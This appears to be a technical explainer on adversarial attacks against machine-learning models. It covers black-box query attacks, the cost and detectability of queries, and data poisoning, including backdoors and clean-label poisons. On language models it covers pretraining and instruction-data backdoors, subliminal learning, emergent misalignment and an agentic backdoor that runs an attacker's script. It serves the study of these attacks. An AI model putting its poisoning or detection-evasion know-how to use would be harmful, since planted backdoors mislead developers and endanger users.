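| Target returns | Attacker wants | Attack | Success rate | Median queries | Cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scores | Any wrong answer | Andriushchenko and colleagues | 100% | 11 | $0.03 |
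| Label only | Any wrong answer | Liu and colleagues | 100% | 39 | $0.09 |
| All scores | Chosen answer | Ilyas and colleagues | 99.2% | 11,550 | $28 |
| Top label and score | Chosen answer | Ilyas and colleagues | 93.6% | 49,624 | $119 |
| Label only | Chosen answer | Ilyas and colleagues | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,480 |

Hiding the scores is now a weak defence against an attacker who will accept any mistake, because it only raises the median from 11 queries to 39. Forcing a chosen answer takes many more queries, but the last three rows date from 2018 and overstate how many are needed now. The boundary table shows that HopSkipJump had cut label-only attacks of this kind to tens of thousands of queries by 2019.

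Attackers can also combine queries with a substitute model, using its gradients to help choose which directions to try. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure* takes this approach, as does one version of the attack in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025), which reports better results than 13 earlier methods. According to Liu and colleagues, this approach works much less well when the substitute's design differs from the target's.

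### A guarantee with conditions

None of these methods promises to succeed. Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, set out to prove that an attack on a black-box model will work within a fixed number of rounds. They want to give testers a way of showing that a model falls short of a robustness standard. Their method trains a substitute and corrects it with each failure:

1. The tester queries the target with 300 images, consisting of the original and the 299 nearest to it in a random sample of 10,000.
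2. The tester trains a small substitute on the answers and makes an adversarial example on it.
3. The tester tries this candidate on the target. If it fails, the tester adds it to the training set with the target's label, narrows the permitted region around it and returns to step 2.

The proof depends on this narrowing. Each gap between successive candidates is at most 99% of the one before, so after enough rounds two successive candidates are almost identical. The substitute has learned the target's label for the earlier one by some margin m. If the substitute's scores never change faster than a slope s, it must give both candidates the same label once they are less than m/s apart. But the tester chose the new candidate because the substitute misclassifies it. The target must therefore have misclassified the earlier candidate too, which means the attack had already succeeded.

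This argument assumes that the substitute fits every labelled point by the margin, that its slopes stay bounded, and that the tester can fool it in every round. The last assumption is the most demanding, because the permitted region keeps shrinking around inputs that the substitute has just learned to classify correctly. If the target has no adversarial examples in the starting region, at least one assumption must fail, so the proof doesn't show that every black-box model can be fooled. Chistyakova and Pautov argue that testers can check the assumptions in practice, and list relaxing the last one as future work.

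The guarantee may also take effect too late to matter. For example, with a starting radius of 0.125, a margin of 0.1 and a maximum slope of 10, the gap would become small enough only after 252 reductions. Most of the experiments allowed 500 queries and used the first 300 for training data, leaving 200.

The method nevertheless succeeded on all 100 images in every experiment. It used about 490 queries per image on ImageNet, partly because it keeps searching for a smaller change after its first success. The changes were large, averaging 0.153 (39 brightness steps) on ResNet-50 with labels only, about five times the usual budget. That average exceeds the stated starting radius, so some searches apparently covered a wider region.

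### Testing before the strike

If an attacker searches for an input by querying the target, the search ends with one that has just worked, so it needs no separate test. Candidates prepared on a substitute still have to be tested, either on an offline copy or with a few queries to the target. MITRE calls this step Verify Attack in ATLAS and rates it "Demonstrated". According to MITRE, the attacker can then wait for a convenient time to attack, and may test an input digitally before using it in a physical setting.

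Suppose an attacker has ten candidate inputs, each with an independent 20% chance of fooling the target. Testing them one by one and stopping at the first success raises the attacker's chance of success from 20%, for an untested pick, to 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰), provided the target's answers don't change between the test and the attack. This testing takes 4.5 queries on average.

Someone sending spam can skip the test and send all ten versions. Testing matters more when the attacker has only one chance or a failed attempt would alert the victim.

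In practice the outcomes are correlated, because candidates often fail for the same reasons. They may all come from the same substitute model, whose quirks the target lacks, or from an original image that the target classifies by a wide margin. Suppose 40% of the candidates succeed against half of all targets and none succeed against the other half. The average success rate is still 0.2, but the chance that ten candidates include a success drops to 0.5 × (1 − 0.6¹⁰) = 0.50.

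In that case, after five failures in a row, the chance that the sixth candidate works is about 3%, whereas it would still be 20% if outcomes were independent. The attacker would do better to change the substitute or the method than to keep testing similar candidates. Mamede and colleagues' results show some of this correlation. Their best-of-many rate was 96.37%, but it would have been above 99.99% if outcomes had been independent at their average success rates.

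### Why a successful test can go stale

A test shows that an input worked on one version of the model under one set of conditions. If the developer retrains the model, its decision boundary moves. Inputs from a boundary search are especially fragile because the search stops at the smallest change that works, so a slight shift can put them back on the correct side. An attacker can make an input more durable by pushing it further past the boundary, but the change is then larger and more visible. Devices running the same model may also install updates at different times, so an input could work on some and fail on others.

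Language models often choose each token by chance, so a prompt that succeeds once can fail the next time. Suppose an attacker tries 100 prompts that each work 5% of the time. About five will pass a single test, but each of those five has only a 5% chance of working in the real attack. To be 95% confident that a prompt works at least 95% of the time, the attacker would need 59 successes in a row.

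Random answers also disrupt boundary searches, because one misleading label can send the halving step into the wrong half of the line. *PopSkipJump* (2021) adapts HopSkipJump to classifiers that give random answers.

In physical attacks, the camera adds variation that a digital test leaves out. The driving attack described earlier failed in some simulations of rain and low sun, even though its designers had prepared the images for varied conditions. Trying a printed object in front of a similar camera would be a better test, but the attacker still can't control the weather or the viewing angle during the real attack.

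### What queries cost the attacker

Money and time are minor obstacles for most of these attacks. Chen and colleagues noted in 2019 that Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute. At that rate, 11,550 queries take under seven minutes and 2.7 million take 25 hours.

The record that queries leave can matter more. A search sends many slightly altered copies of one picture, and *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) notes that decision-based attacks often need up to tens of thousands of these queries. Chen and colleagues pointed out that a service could treat a burst of similar queries as fraud. A single verification query gives a monitoring system much less evidence of an attack.

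The number of queries therefore affects the risk of exposure as well as the cost. If each query had an independent 1% chance of exposing the attacker, the average test, with 4.5 queries, would carry a risk of about 4%. A search of 97 queries, the average for Liu and colleagues' successful attacks under a limit of 500, would carry a risk of 62%, and a search of 11,550 queries would almost certainly be noticed. An attacker with an exact offline copy of the target avoids this risk.

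## Designing poisoned training examples

Poisoning changes the target model itself through its training data, while the attacks described so far change only the model's inputs. The attacker has to prepare the poisoned examples before the finished model exists, usually without seeing the rest of the training data.

A very simple example is a classifier that averages the training points in each of two classes and puts its threshold midway between the means. With 100 points in each class and means of 0 and 10, the threshold is 5, so the classifier assigns an input at 5.5 to the second class. The attacker adds ten points at 21 and labels them as the first class. That class's mean becomes (100 × 0 + 10 × 21)/110 = 1.91, the threshold moves to 5.95, and the classifier now assigns the unaltered input at 5.5 to the first class.

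The attacker can also work backwards from the goal. The input changes class once the first mean exceeds 1, so ten points beyond 11 are enough. But points labelled as the first class look suspicious if they lie deep in the second. Every other input between 5 and 5.95 also changes class, which the developer may notice when testing the model. Much of the work on poisoning tries to avoid one or both of these problems.

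### A problem inside a problem

In general, the attacker wants to

choose the poison P to minimise A(θ*), where θ* is the θ that minimises L over the clean data and P together.

L is the ordinary training loss and A is the attacker's loss, for example the loss on one chosen input with a wrong answer as its label. Researchers call this bilevel, or two-level, optimisation because it has an inner problem, the victim's training, and an outer problem, the attacker's choice of data.

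In the threshold example, training consists of taking two averages, so the attacker has a formula for θ*. A neural network has no such formula. As *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) explains, the poison affects the attacker's loss only indirectly, through the trained parameters. The attacker would have to trace the effect of each poisoned pixel through the whole training run, or estimate how the finished parameters would shift:

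change in θ* ≈ −H⁻¹ × (change in the training gradient when the poison changes).

H, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives with one entry for every pair of parameters, so for a network with 10 million parameters it has 100 trillion entries. *Penalty Method for Inversion-Free Deep Bilevel Optimization* (2019) also cites a proof that two-level problems are NP-hard even when the outer function is linear and the inner one quadratic, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently.

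Early attacks therefore targeted simple models whose training problem the attacker could solve exactly, according to *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020). Researchers still use such models to test solvers for two-level optimization problems. *Bilevel Optimization with a Lower-level Contraction* (2022) adds noise to the training images of a linear digit classifier, whose training loss has a single lowest point. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026) poisons a regression with 100 training points.

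For neural networks, attackers have to approximate a solution to the two-level problem. One method, which *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) calls back-gradient descent, avoids solving the training problem in full. MetaPoison (2020) simulates a couple of training steps on each of 24 partly trained networks and computes gradients through those steps. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) estimate that MetaPoison requires roughly 8,900 passes through the training data, whereas training a network normally takes a few hundred at most. *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that this heavy computation makes rules of thumb attractive to attackers. The best-known designs are rules of thumb for the two-level problem.

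### Flipped labels and backdoors

In label flipping, the attacker changes the labels of some training examples but not the inputs. The attacker needs control over labels, which a dishonest annotator would have, but no gradients or knowledge of the model. In the threshold example, relabeling ten of the points at 10 as the first class raises the threshold to 5.45, just short of the input at 5.5, and relabeling twelve raises it to 5.54.

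Label flipping tends to damage whole classes of inputs, which makes it easy to notice. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) cite an earlier poisoning attack on collaboratively trained models that made a chosen class fail 99% of the time. They expected routine accuracy tests to expose that attack, and their own design avoids this by limiting the damage to inputs that carry a trigger.

To build such a backdoor, the attacker copies some training images, adds the trigger to each copy and gives the copies the wrong label. The originals keep their correct labels, so to fit all the data, the model must learn that the trigger overrides everything else in the image. In one backdoored digit classifier, Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters that responded specifically to the trigger.

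BadNets tested all 90 pairings of a true digit with a wrong one, using a single bright pixel as the trigger. The classifiers gave the attacker's label for at least 99.91% of marked images, and their error rate on unmarked digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. The paper also backdoored detectors of US traffic signs, using three kinds of sticker as triggers. These detectors misclassified 90.3% to 94.2% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on unmarked signs was 87.1% to 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for the clean detector. With one of the stickers, however, accuracy on unmarked speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a buyer who checked each class separately might notice.

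A related backdoor partly survived retraining. After Gu and colleagues adapted a backdoored detector to Swedish signs using clean data, the trigger still lowered its accuracy from 74.9% to 61.6%.

These 2017 results assume a powerful attacker, a contractor who trains the model for the victim. Gu and colleagues sometimes had to adjust the training settings to make the backdoored digit classifiers learn, which someone who only contributes data can't do. The attacker must also be able to add the trigger to an input once the model is in use. Triggers have since become more varied. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists faint changes to an image, visual patterns, particular tokens, whole sentences and writing styles.

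### Poisons with correct labels

Someone inspecting a backdoored dataset may notice a stop sign labelled as a speed-limit sign. Clean-label poisons avoid this risk because each image appears to match its label. They usually aim at a single input, the target image, which the attacker doesn't alter.

Poison Frogs (2018) does this by feature collision. The last layer of a classifier works on features, a list of numbers that the earlier layers compute from the image. Let φ(x) be the features of x, t the target image, and b an ordinary image from the class that the attacker wants the model to give t. The attacker solves

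minimise ‖φ(b + δ) − φ(t)‖² + β × ‖δ‖²,

where β (beta) sets how strongly to keep the altered image close to b. If t is an otter and b a dog, the result looks like a dog and has the correct label "dog", but its features are close to the otter's. When the victim trains the last layer to call that point a dog, the otter usually ends up on the dog side of the boundary as well.

This works only if the attacker knows φ and φ stays nearly fixed while the victim trains. Both conditions can hold when the victim starts from a public pretrained model and trains only the last layer. If the victim trains the whole network from scratch, the features change and the collision usually disappears.

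Geiping and colleagues designed an attack for that harder case. The most direct way to make a model call the otter a dog would be to add the otter to the training data with the label "dog". Each training step would then follow the gradient

g_a = gradient of L(f(t; θ), w) with respect to θ,

where w is the wrong label. The attacker can't insert the mislabelled otter without risking discovery, but can alter correctly labelled dog pictures so that their combined training gradient points the same way. The attack minimises

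B = 1 − cos( g_a, Σ gᵢ ), subject to ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε for every poisoned image,

where gᵢ is the gradient of L(f(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), yᵢ) with respect to θ, and yᵢ is the image's correct label. This cosine resembles the one that governs transfer, but the slopes here are for the model's parameters instead of the input's pixels.

Suppose a model has two parameters, the gradient of the attacker's loss, g_a, is (3, −1), and the gradient on the unaltered dog pictures is (−1, 2). A training step of size 0.1 on those pictures changes the attacker's loss by about −0.1 × (3 × −1 + −1 × 2) = +0.5, which moves the model away from the attacker's goal. If the alterations change the pictures' gradient to (2, −2), the same size step changes the loss by about −0.1 × (3 × 2 + −1 × −2) = −0.8, so the model moves towards the attacker's goal even though the pictures are correctly labelled.

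Geiping and colleagues prove that this kind of training drives the gradient of the attacker's loss to zero if the alignment persists and the steps are small enough. The attacker can't guarantee the alignment, because the attack optimises it for only one set of parameters, and the victim model's parameters change at every step. In the training run they measured, however, the average alignment stayed positive throughout.

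The attacker needs one trained model of the victim's design but not the victim's full training set, starting parameters or data order. The next table compares four poison designs on CIFAR-10 with networks trained from scratch. Bullseye refines feature collision by surrounding the target with several poisons.

| Design | Small network, budget 32/255 | ResNet-18, budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 86.25% | 90.00% |
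| MetaPoison | 35.00% | 42.50% |
| Bullseye | 78.75% | 3.75% |
| Poison Frogs | 52.50% | 1.25% |

Each figure is an average over only ten target images, with eight victim models for each, so the smaller differences mean little. Bullseye and Poison Frogs also ran in Geiping and colleagues' framework, outside the fine-tuning setting they were designed for.

Gradient matching also required little enough computation to use on ImageNet, which has over a million training images. Geiping and colleagues needed less than four hours on one graphics processor, compared with an estimated 500 days for MetaPoison. The attack succeeded on 80% of ResNet-18 models with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

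Designing poisons depends on guessing how the victim will train. Many developers randomly shift, crop and mirror images during training, and this cut the success of poisons made without those changes from 100% to 32.5%. Applying the same random changes while making the poisons restored success to 91.25%. The victim's architecture also matters. In a separate benchmark, poisons made on one ResNet-18 succeeded against 45% of ResNet-18 models but only 8% of VGG11 models. Adding VGG11 networks to the attacker's ensemble raised success against VGG11 to 35%. When Geiping and colleagues uploaded a poisoned dataset to Google's automatic training service, whose design they could not see, the resulting model ranked the wrong label first in one run out of five.

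### Three kinds of language-model data

Developers usually train a language model in stages, and poisoned data works differently in each. Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, instruction tuning teaches it to answer requests, and preference training adjusts its answers towards those that people like.

In pretraining, the model's loss is lowest when its probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. Suppose 30 passages report that a little-known compound does not cure a disease, and an attacker adds 70 that say it does. If p is the probability that the model gives to "it does", the average loss is −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.7. With 10,000 accurate passages, the same 70 would raise p to only 0.7%. This is a simplification, because real models also generalise from related text. But it suggests why obscure claims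 are easier to plant, and why attackers choose rare triggers, for which there are no clean examples to counteract the poisoned ones. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine, 2025) describes experiments by Zhang and colleagues in which false beliefs and other effects planted in pretraining survived both later stages of training.

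Instruction data pairs requests with answers, so the attacker can demonstrate the unwanted behaviour directly. Abbas and colleagues cite Wan and colleagues (2023), who spread about 100 poisoned examples across many tasks and made the model fail whenever an input mentioned a particular public figure.

The trigger can also be a feature of ordinary people's writing, such as dialect. Abbas and colleagues added machine-written requests in African American Vernacular English, paired with toxic answers, to a public instruction dataset and fine-tuned two small Llama models on the result. An automatic classifier rated the models' answers to requests in that dialect as markedly more toxic, while answers to the same requests in standard English changed little. An attacker who uses this kind of trigger doesn't have to do anything after training, because people who write that way activate it.

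Preference data consists of pairs of answers with a label for the better one. Developers often use it to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score r, and then train the language model to earn high scores. A common reward model predicts that people prefer answer a to answer b with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))).

If the reward model scores answer a 2 points above answer b, it predicts an 88% chance that a is preferred. A correctly labelled comparison then widens the gap with a force of 0.12, the remaining error, while a flipped label narrows it with a force of 0.88. One flipped label therefore offsets about seven correct ones at this gap. Abbas and colleagues describe RankPoison (2024), in which a dishonest annotator flipped labels in this way and the language model learned to write noticeably longer answers. Attacks on this stage can need a larger share of the data, possibly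 because the poison affects the language model only through the reward model.

### Traits carried by unrelated data

All these poisons contain some sign of their purpose, such as a wrong label, a false claim or a toxic answer. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning, in which the training data has no apparent connection with the behaviour it produces.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the standard experiment:

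1. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
2. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
3. They fine-tune a "student", which starts as an identical copy of the teacher's underlying model, on the remaining lists. The student never sees the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it often names the cat.

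Researchers disagree about the mechanism. One proposal is that a model's tokens are entangled, so raising the probability of "owl" also raises the probability of certain numbers, and training on those numbers makes "owl" more likely. Other evidence suggests that the effect comes from the few positions in each list where the teacher's instruction changes which digit it writes. According to Nief and colleagues, an earlier study eliminated the effect by ignoring those positions during training.

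Nief and colleagues considered the effect too fragile to be a dependable channel. They fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the model's original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. The correction's rank limits how many independent directions it can change. Transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. A student trained with its usual system prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the same prompt, but in 12.9% when tested without one. The untrained model mentioned them in 8.9%.

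Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, showed that part of this pattern came from the training settings. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, students with the lowest ranks picked up the trait most strongly. With about 25,800 number lists, a rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. But with 500,000 different lists, training all the weights also transferred the trait strongly, so subliminal learning isn't just an artifact of LoRA. They suggest that limits on training and larger datasets both favour simple solutions, and that a fondness for cats is a simpler way to fit the lists than memorising them. An attacker still can't choose the victim's training method. The reported results also use the learning rate that gave the most transfer in each setting, which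 a real victim may not use.

More complicated traits can also pass from teacher to student in this way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a request contained a woman's name, then trained a student model on the teacher's number lists. The student answered 23.5% of requests with women's names in French, and none of those with men's names. In another experiment, students trained on number lists from a teacher that cheated at computer chess tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

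In both of these experiments, however, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for 32 possible tokens at each position. Someone who plants ordinary text in a dataset supplies only the tokens. In a test where the teacher had learned to imitate a small random neural network, the student explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs when it learned from probabilities and none when it learned from text. Text did pass on some skill at counting letters, raising accuracy from 27.3% to as much as 59.8%. The evidence that text alone can carry a simple preference is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it can carry a complicated hidden behaviour.

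An attacker may not even need to write any data. Feng and colleagues also tested a method called logit-linear selection, which chooses pairs from an existing preference dataset. For a request with a preferred answer a and a rejected answer b, it computes

w = [log P(a) − log P(b)] with the teacher's hidden instruction − [log P(a) − log P(b)] without it.

If the teacher assigns the two answers equal probability without the instruction, and the instruction raises log P(a) by 2 and lowers log P(b) by 1, then w = 3. Training on the pairs with the highest w can give the student the instructed preference. Every pair is genuine, so an inspector who reads them one at a time would find nothing fabricated, because the bias lies in the selection. The transfer again depended on the victim's settings, and one weak setting produced hardly any transfer.

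*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) describes the patterns in subliminal data as invisible to human inspection. Standard subliminal learning works best when the teacher and student share an underlying model, which seriously restricts an attacker who doesn't know which model the victim will train. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary-looking answers to everyday instructions can carry a hidden sentiment between unrelated model families.

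### Narrow data with broad effects

Inspecting training data can sometimes reveal a flaw without showing how broadly it will change the model's behavior. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model fine-tuned only to write insecure code also began to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The broad change largely disappeared when they presented similar code as requested for teaching.

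One explanation is that the model treats the data as evidence about its author. Competently written code that contains security flaws without disclosing them suggests a malicious writer, and the model adopts that character everywhere. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this with an experiment on a pattern in the model's internal activity that was present before fine-tuning. Suppressing the pattern throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to a model with no bad training produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of cases. Spreading the same amount of bad data over more subjects made the broad misalignment stronger.

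Mixing harmless examples into the poisoned data can make the resulting misalignment conditional instead of removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. Of these, 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but it gave them 1.4% to 8.7% of the time on three versions of the questions with a fishing or sea theme.

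The effect was larger with insecure code. Models trained on 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversation behaved almost normally in the standard test, but when a system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 31.2%. The models had linked the bad behaviour to the format in which it appeared, although nobody had designed a trigger. An attacker can therefore create this kind of backdoor without planning to, but with less control over what activates it.

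In the threshold example, clean data weakens the poison. With 1,000 clean points in each class instead of 100, the ten points at 21 would move the threshold by only 0.10. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) describes cases where clean data strengthens the poison. A teacher model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 number lists for requests that contained a particular user name. A student trained on these lists alone never answered in German. A student trained on the same lists plus 100,000 clean ones, written without the instruction for requests that lacked the name, answered in German for 72.0% of requests containing the name and for none of the others.

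They explain this with a simple regression. In the poisoned lists, the task (continuing numbers) and the trigger (the name) always occur together, so the model can't tell which of them goes with German. It attributes German mostly to the task, which is the more prominent feature, and an ordinary conversation contains no such task. The clean lists show the task without German, which leaves the name as the explanation. The share of the trait that the trigger brings out is

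S = 1 / ( 1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c) ),

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned task. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists attributing the trait to the task and to the trigger. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give S = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76, while adding unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03.

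The formula fits the general pattern but not every result. It doesn't predict that one of the study's two small language models would learn the trait from poisoned lists alone when there were 50,000 or more of them. The effect also appeared in a digit classifier with a corner patch as the trigger, where adding correctly labelled digits raised the backdoor's success rate from 9.8% to 60.5% on digits that the attacker had never poisoned.

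This makes the poisoned data harder for the attacker to test as well as for the defender to inspect. An attacker who trained a model on only the 5,000 lists would have concluded that they didn't work. A reliable test requires training a model on a mixture like the victim's, and the attacker often doesn't know what else the victim will use.

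## How much poisoned data is needed and how it gets in

An attacker can plan a poisoning attack without knowing how much clean data the victim will use if success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. For a large language model trained on 10 trillion tokens, poisoning 0.1% of the data would take 10 billion tokens, or about 6 million documents of 1,680 tokens each. If a fixed number is enough, the attacker might need only a few hundred documents.

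### A fixed number of documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this by training language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the smallest model was trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran each setup three times, for 72 models in all.

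The poisoned data created a denial-of-service backdoor, which makes a model write gibberish after a trigger. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers counted an attack as successful if perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

Perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made no visible difference to the attack. The backdoor also appeared at about the same point in training for all sizes.

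A second backdoor made the model switch from English to German. To save computing time, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen, with one exception. Packing many of them into the same batch, the group of examples used in a single training step, raised the number needed, perhaps because the model has to take a certain number of separate steps on poisoned data. An attacker whose documents are scattered through a huge corpus would rarely have this problem.

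The same pattern held in fine-tuning. The researchers planted backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo that made the models answer requests they would otherwise refuse. For the Llama model, increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

In the threshold example, more clean data diluted the poison because clean and poisoned points affected the same average. Clean text doesn't dilute the poison in the same way when the trigger is rare, because it contains no examples of the trigger to counteract the poisoned ones. It can still weaken the association between the trigger and the poisoned behavior indirectly, because all of the training changes the same parameters. Larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples, which may offset some of this weakening.

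The largest corpus in the study was 22 times the size of the smallest model's corpus at the standard ratio. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens would be 58 times the size of that largest corpus, so applying the result to the biggest commercial models is still an extrapolation.

### When the share matters

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, reported their results as percentages, but the results are also consistent with an attack needing a fixed amount of poisoned data. They trained every model, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on the same 100 billion tokens, so a given percentage was always the same number of tokens, and the experiment could not show which of the two matters. Poisoning 0.001% of the data (1 million tokens) was enough for a clear gibberish backdoor, but 0.0001% (100,000 tokens) was not. Souly and colleagues' 420,000 tokens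 fall between these amounts.

The share does matter when the aim is to make a model worse in general. That kind of poison has no trigger and competes with clean text throughout training. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, Δ, and found that it approximately follows

Δ ≈ C × r^a,

where r is the poisoned share of the training tokens and C and a are fitted constants. If a is 1, cutting the share to a tenth cuts the damage to a tenth. If a is 2, it cuts the damage to a hundredth. The simplest theory predicts 2. A fully trained model sits at the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss, where the surface is nearly flat, so moving the parameters by an amount proportional to r raises the loss only in proportion to r². The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and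 over the course of training. Even for this kind of damage, no single percentage marks the danger level.

In fine-tuning, the share of poisoned data can also affect whether a backdoor stays hidden. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to make an extra, malicious software call whenever the date in its instructions reached a chosen year. Across 161 runs, they varied the numbers of poisoned and clean conversations separately. Whatever the share, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples and commonly did from about 1,000. But when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 successful backdoors stayed inactive on at least 98% of ordinary requests, compared with 31 of 36 when poisoned examples made up half the data or less. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so these runs are a weaker test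 of the fixed-number result than the pretraining experiments.

Chance also had a large effect near the boundary. Four runs with the same numbers of examples ended with almost the same training loss, yet the backdoor fired on 23% of triggered requests in one run and 99.7% in another.

### Harder behaviours need more poison

Even if the number of poisoned examples needed doesn't grow with the corpus, it varies widely with what the attacker wants the model to learn. In *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for poisoned instruction data, ten examples could bias a model's answers on a chosen task. Mentioning the attacker's subject five times in each example, rather than once, roughly doubled the success rate. Models also generalised from ten examples to other years or places more readily than to other people's names. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a task in which some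 backdoors reached at least 99% success with 100 poisoned examples (1% of the data), while others stayed below 8% even when 2% of the data was poisoned.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) give the strongest reason not to treat 250 as a universal number in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They tried to make an agent that runs commands on a user's computer download and run a script from the attacker's server. They poisoned only the pretraining data, and the models then went through clean instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task.

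In one version, the trigger was a rare string, which the attacker has to place where the agent will read it. In the other, it was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could occur naturally on that company's machines. The table gives the percentage of triggered prompts for which the fully trained model produced the malicious command in at least one of 32 attempts.

| Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion parameters, rare string | 1.7 billion, rare string | 4 billion, rare string | 4 billion, file path |
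|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0% | 0% | not tested | 0% |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | not tested | 1.4% | not tested |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% | not tested |
| About 500,000 | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% | 92.7% |

Allowing 32 attempts makes the attack look more reliable than it is in a single attempt. In the bottom row, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the command in 50.9% of single attempts with the file path and in 1.8% with the rare string.

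Document counts also don't account for length. Hu and colleagues' documents averaged about 200 tokens, so 2,500 of them contain slightly more text than Souly and colleagues' 250, yet the 2,500 achieved only 1.4%. The more complicated behaviour, the later training or both must have increased the amount of poisoned data needed.

The table doesn't establish whether the number or the share of poisoned documents matters for this backdoor. The first three rows come from single runs, and the results don't rise steadily. The 1.7-billion-parameter model did better with 50,000 documents than with 500,000, although the second case had more poisoned data and a higher share of it. The bottom row averages three runs that differed widely, from 3.8% to 20.0% for the largest model with the rare string.

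### Surviving the rest of training

A backdoor from pretraining is of little use to an attacker if later training removes it. Once their language-switching backdoor was working almost every time, Souly and colleagues trained the model on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they compared only three mixtures and drew no general rule. They did not put their pretrained models through instruction and preference training, so their study doesn't show that 250 documents would leave a working backdoor in a finished chatbot. Hu and colleagues nevertheless cite it as evidence that such backdoors survive that training.

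Zhang and colleagues did run both stages, with 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned. The false beliefs mentioned earlier and two backdoors still had a measurable effect afterwards. The gibberish backdoor worked on up to 100% of prompts, and the other made the model repeat its private instructions. A third backdoor, meant to undo safety training, had no measurable effect after the second stage.

Clean training can even make a backdoor more effective. With the file-path trigger, the success rate of Hu and colleagues' largest model rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after instruction tuning. The researchers tested the model in a conversation format that it hadn't learned in pretraining. Instruction tuning taught it that format and how to issue commands, which allowed the backdoor to work. The wording of the poison also affected the success rate, which was 92.7% at the end of training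 when documents stated the rule in ordinary prose and 3.2% when they were sample conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations overwrite a learned reply more easily than a learned fact.

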